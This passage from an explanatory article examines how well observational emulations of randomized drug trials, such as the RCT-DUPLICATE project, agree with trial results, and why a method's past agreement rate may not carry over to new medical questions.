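A correlation can be high even if the estimates are wrong. If every emulation's estimate were twice the trial's on a logarithmic scale, the correlation would be 1. The criterion in the first row is also lenient when studies are small. Suppose the logarithm of the risk ratio has a standard error of 0.15 in both the trial and the emulation. The difference between the two logarithms then has a standard error of 0.21, so the risk ratios can differ by a factor of about 1.5 and still count as agreeing. If chance were the only source of disagreement, about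 95% of pairs would meet the criterion, compared with the 79% that did.

On average, the emulations' risk ratios were 0.97 times those of the trials, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.03. This is reassuring about the average error but not about any single estimate. In 83% of pairs, the emulation's risk ratio was between 0.70 and 1.43 times the trial's. Suppose a new emulation finds a risk ratio of 0.80, which suggests that the drug lowers the risk by 20%. Even if the error is within that range, a trial could find a risk ratio anywhere from 0.56, a large benefit, to 1.14, a moderate harm.

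An earlier analysis of 29 reviews, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, found the same contrast. The typical ratio between observational and trial results was 0.92, but the analysis classified 43.2% of the differences as "extreme", and 17.6% were statistically significant differences in opposite directions.

### From past trials to the next question

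RCT-DUPLICATE's website, as quoted by Duke University (2022), gives the reasoning behind such projects: if these methods consistently match published trials and predict the results of ongoing ones, researchers gain confidence in future analyses where no trial exists. This reasoning treats past trials as a held-out test in which each case is a medical question. With 32 trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of ±24 percentage points for how often the method agrees with a trial, provided the trials are a random sample of the questions that matter.

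But the RCT-DUPLICATE researchers chose trials that seemed feasible to emulate. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, they had to be able to measure each trial's treatments, main outcome and eligibility criteria in insurance claims. Questions that no trial has tested may not meet these conditions. Doctors also tend to run trials when they are unsure which treatment is better. When they are sure, their treatment choices probably depend more on how ill the patient is, so confounding may be worse.

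Suppose a method agrees with trials 90% of the time when the records include doctors' main reasons for choosing a treatment, and 30% of the time when they don't. If the records included those reasons for 80% of past trials, the method's overall agreement rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. For a new question where the records lack those reasons, its chance of agreeing with a trial is still 30%, however many past trials there are.

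The direction of the error can also vary between questions. In the review by Wang and colleagues, the emulations' risk ratios averaged 24% lower than the trials' for blood clots in the veins and 20% higher for respiratory outcomes. Both figures are uncertain because they come from only nine and five pairs, respectively. Still, a record based mostly on heart disease and cancer, which made up 59% of the pairs, may not apply to a drug for asthma.

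Knowing the trial's result in advance can also inflate a method's record. Suppose an analysis has a 60% chance of agreeing with the trial, and a researcher tries three versions and reports the closest. If the versions were independent, at least one would agree 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of the time. Real versions share data, so the increase would be smaller. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers naturally look harder for mistakes when their result contradicts a famous trial than when it matches.

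All the emulations in the review came after their trials were published, and only 35% of the studies had a publicly available protocol or registration. Wang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Hemkens and colleagues on observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Those earlier studies tended to overestimate treatment effects markedly, with an average ratio of 1.31 for deaths in 16 comparisons. They may also have been less carefully designed, so the contrast doesn't show how much of the difference is due to knowing the trial results.

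Emulating a trial before it ends avoids this problem. In *Assessing the use of observational methods and real-world data* (2023), Wallach, Deng and colleagues did this for two ongoing trials. Two trials are too few to estimate how often the approach works.

A method's record is more useful when the new question is close to one that a trial has answered. Wang and colleagues describe emulating a trial, checking that the results agree, and then applying the same analysis to people the trial left out, such as pregnant women. Suppose a trial found that the drug lowers recovery by 8 percentage points in patients under 75, and an analysis of the hospital's records gives the same result for that group. The hospital could then use the same records and analysis to estimate the effect in older patients. That estimate could still be wrong if, for example, doctors withhold the drug from frail older patients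 and don't record frailty. The comparison with the trial might not reveal this problem, because it would cause little bias in the younger group.
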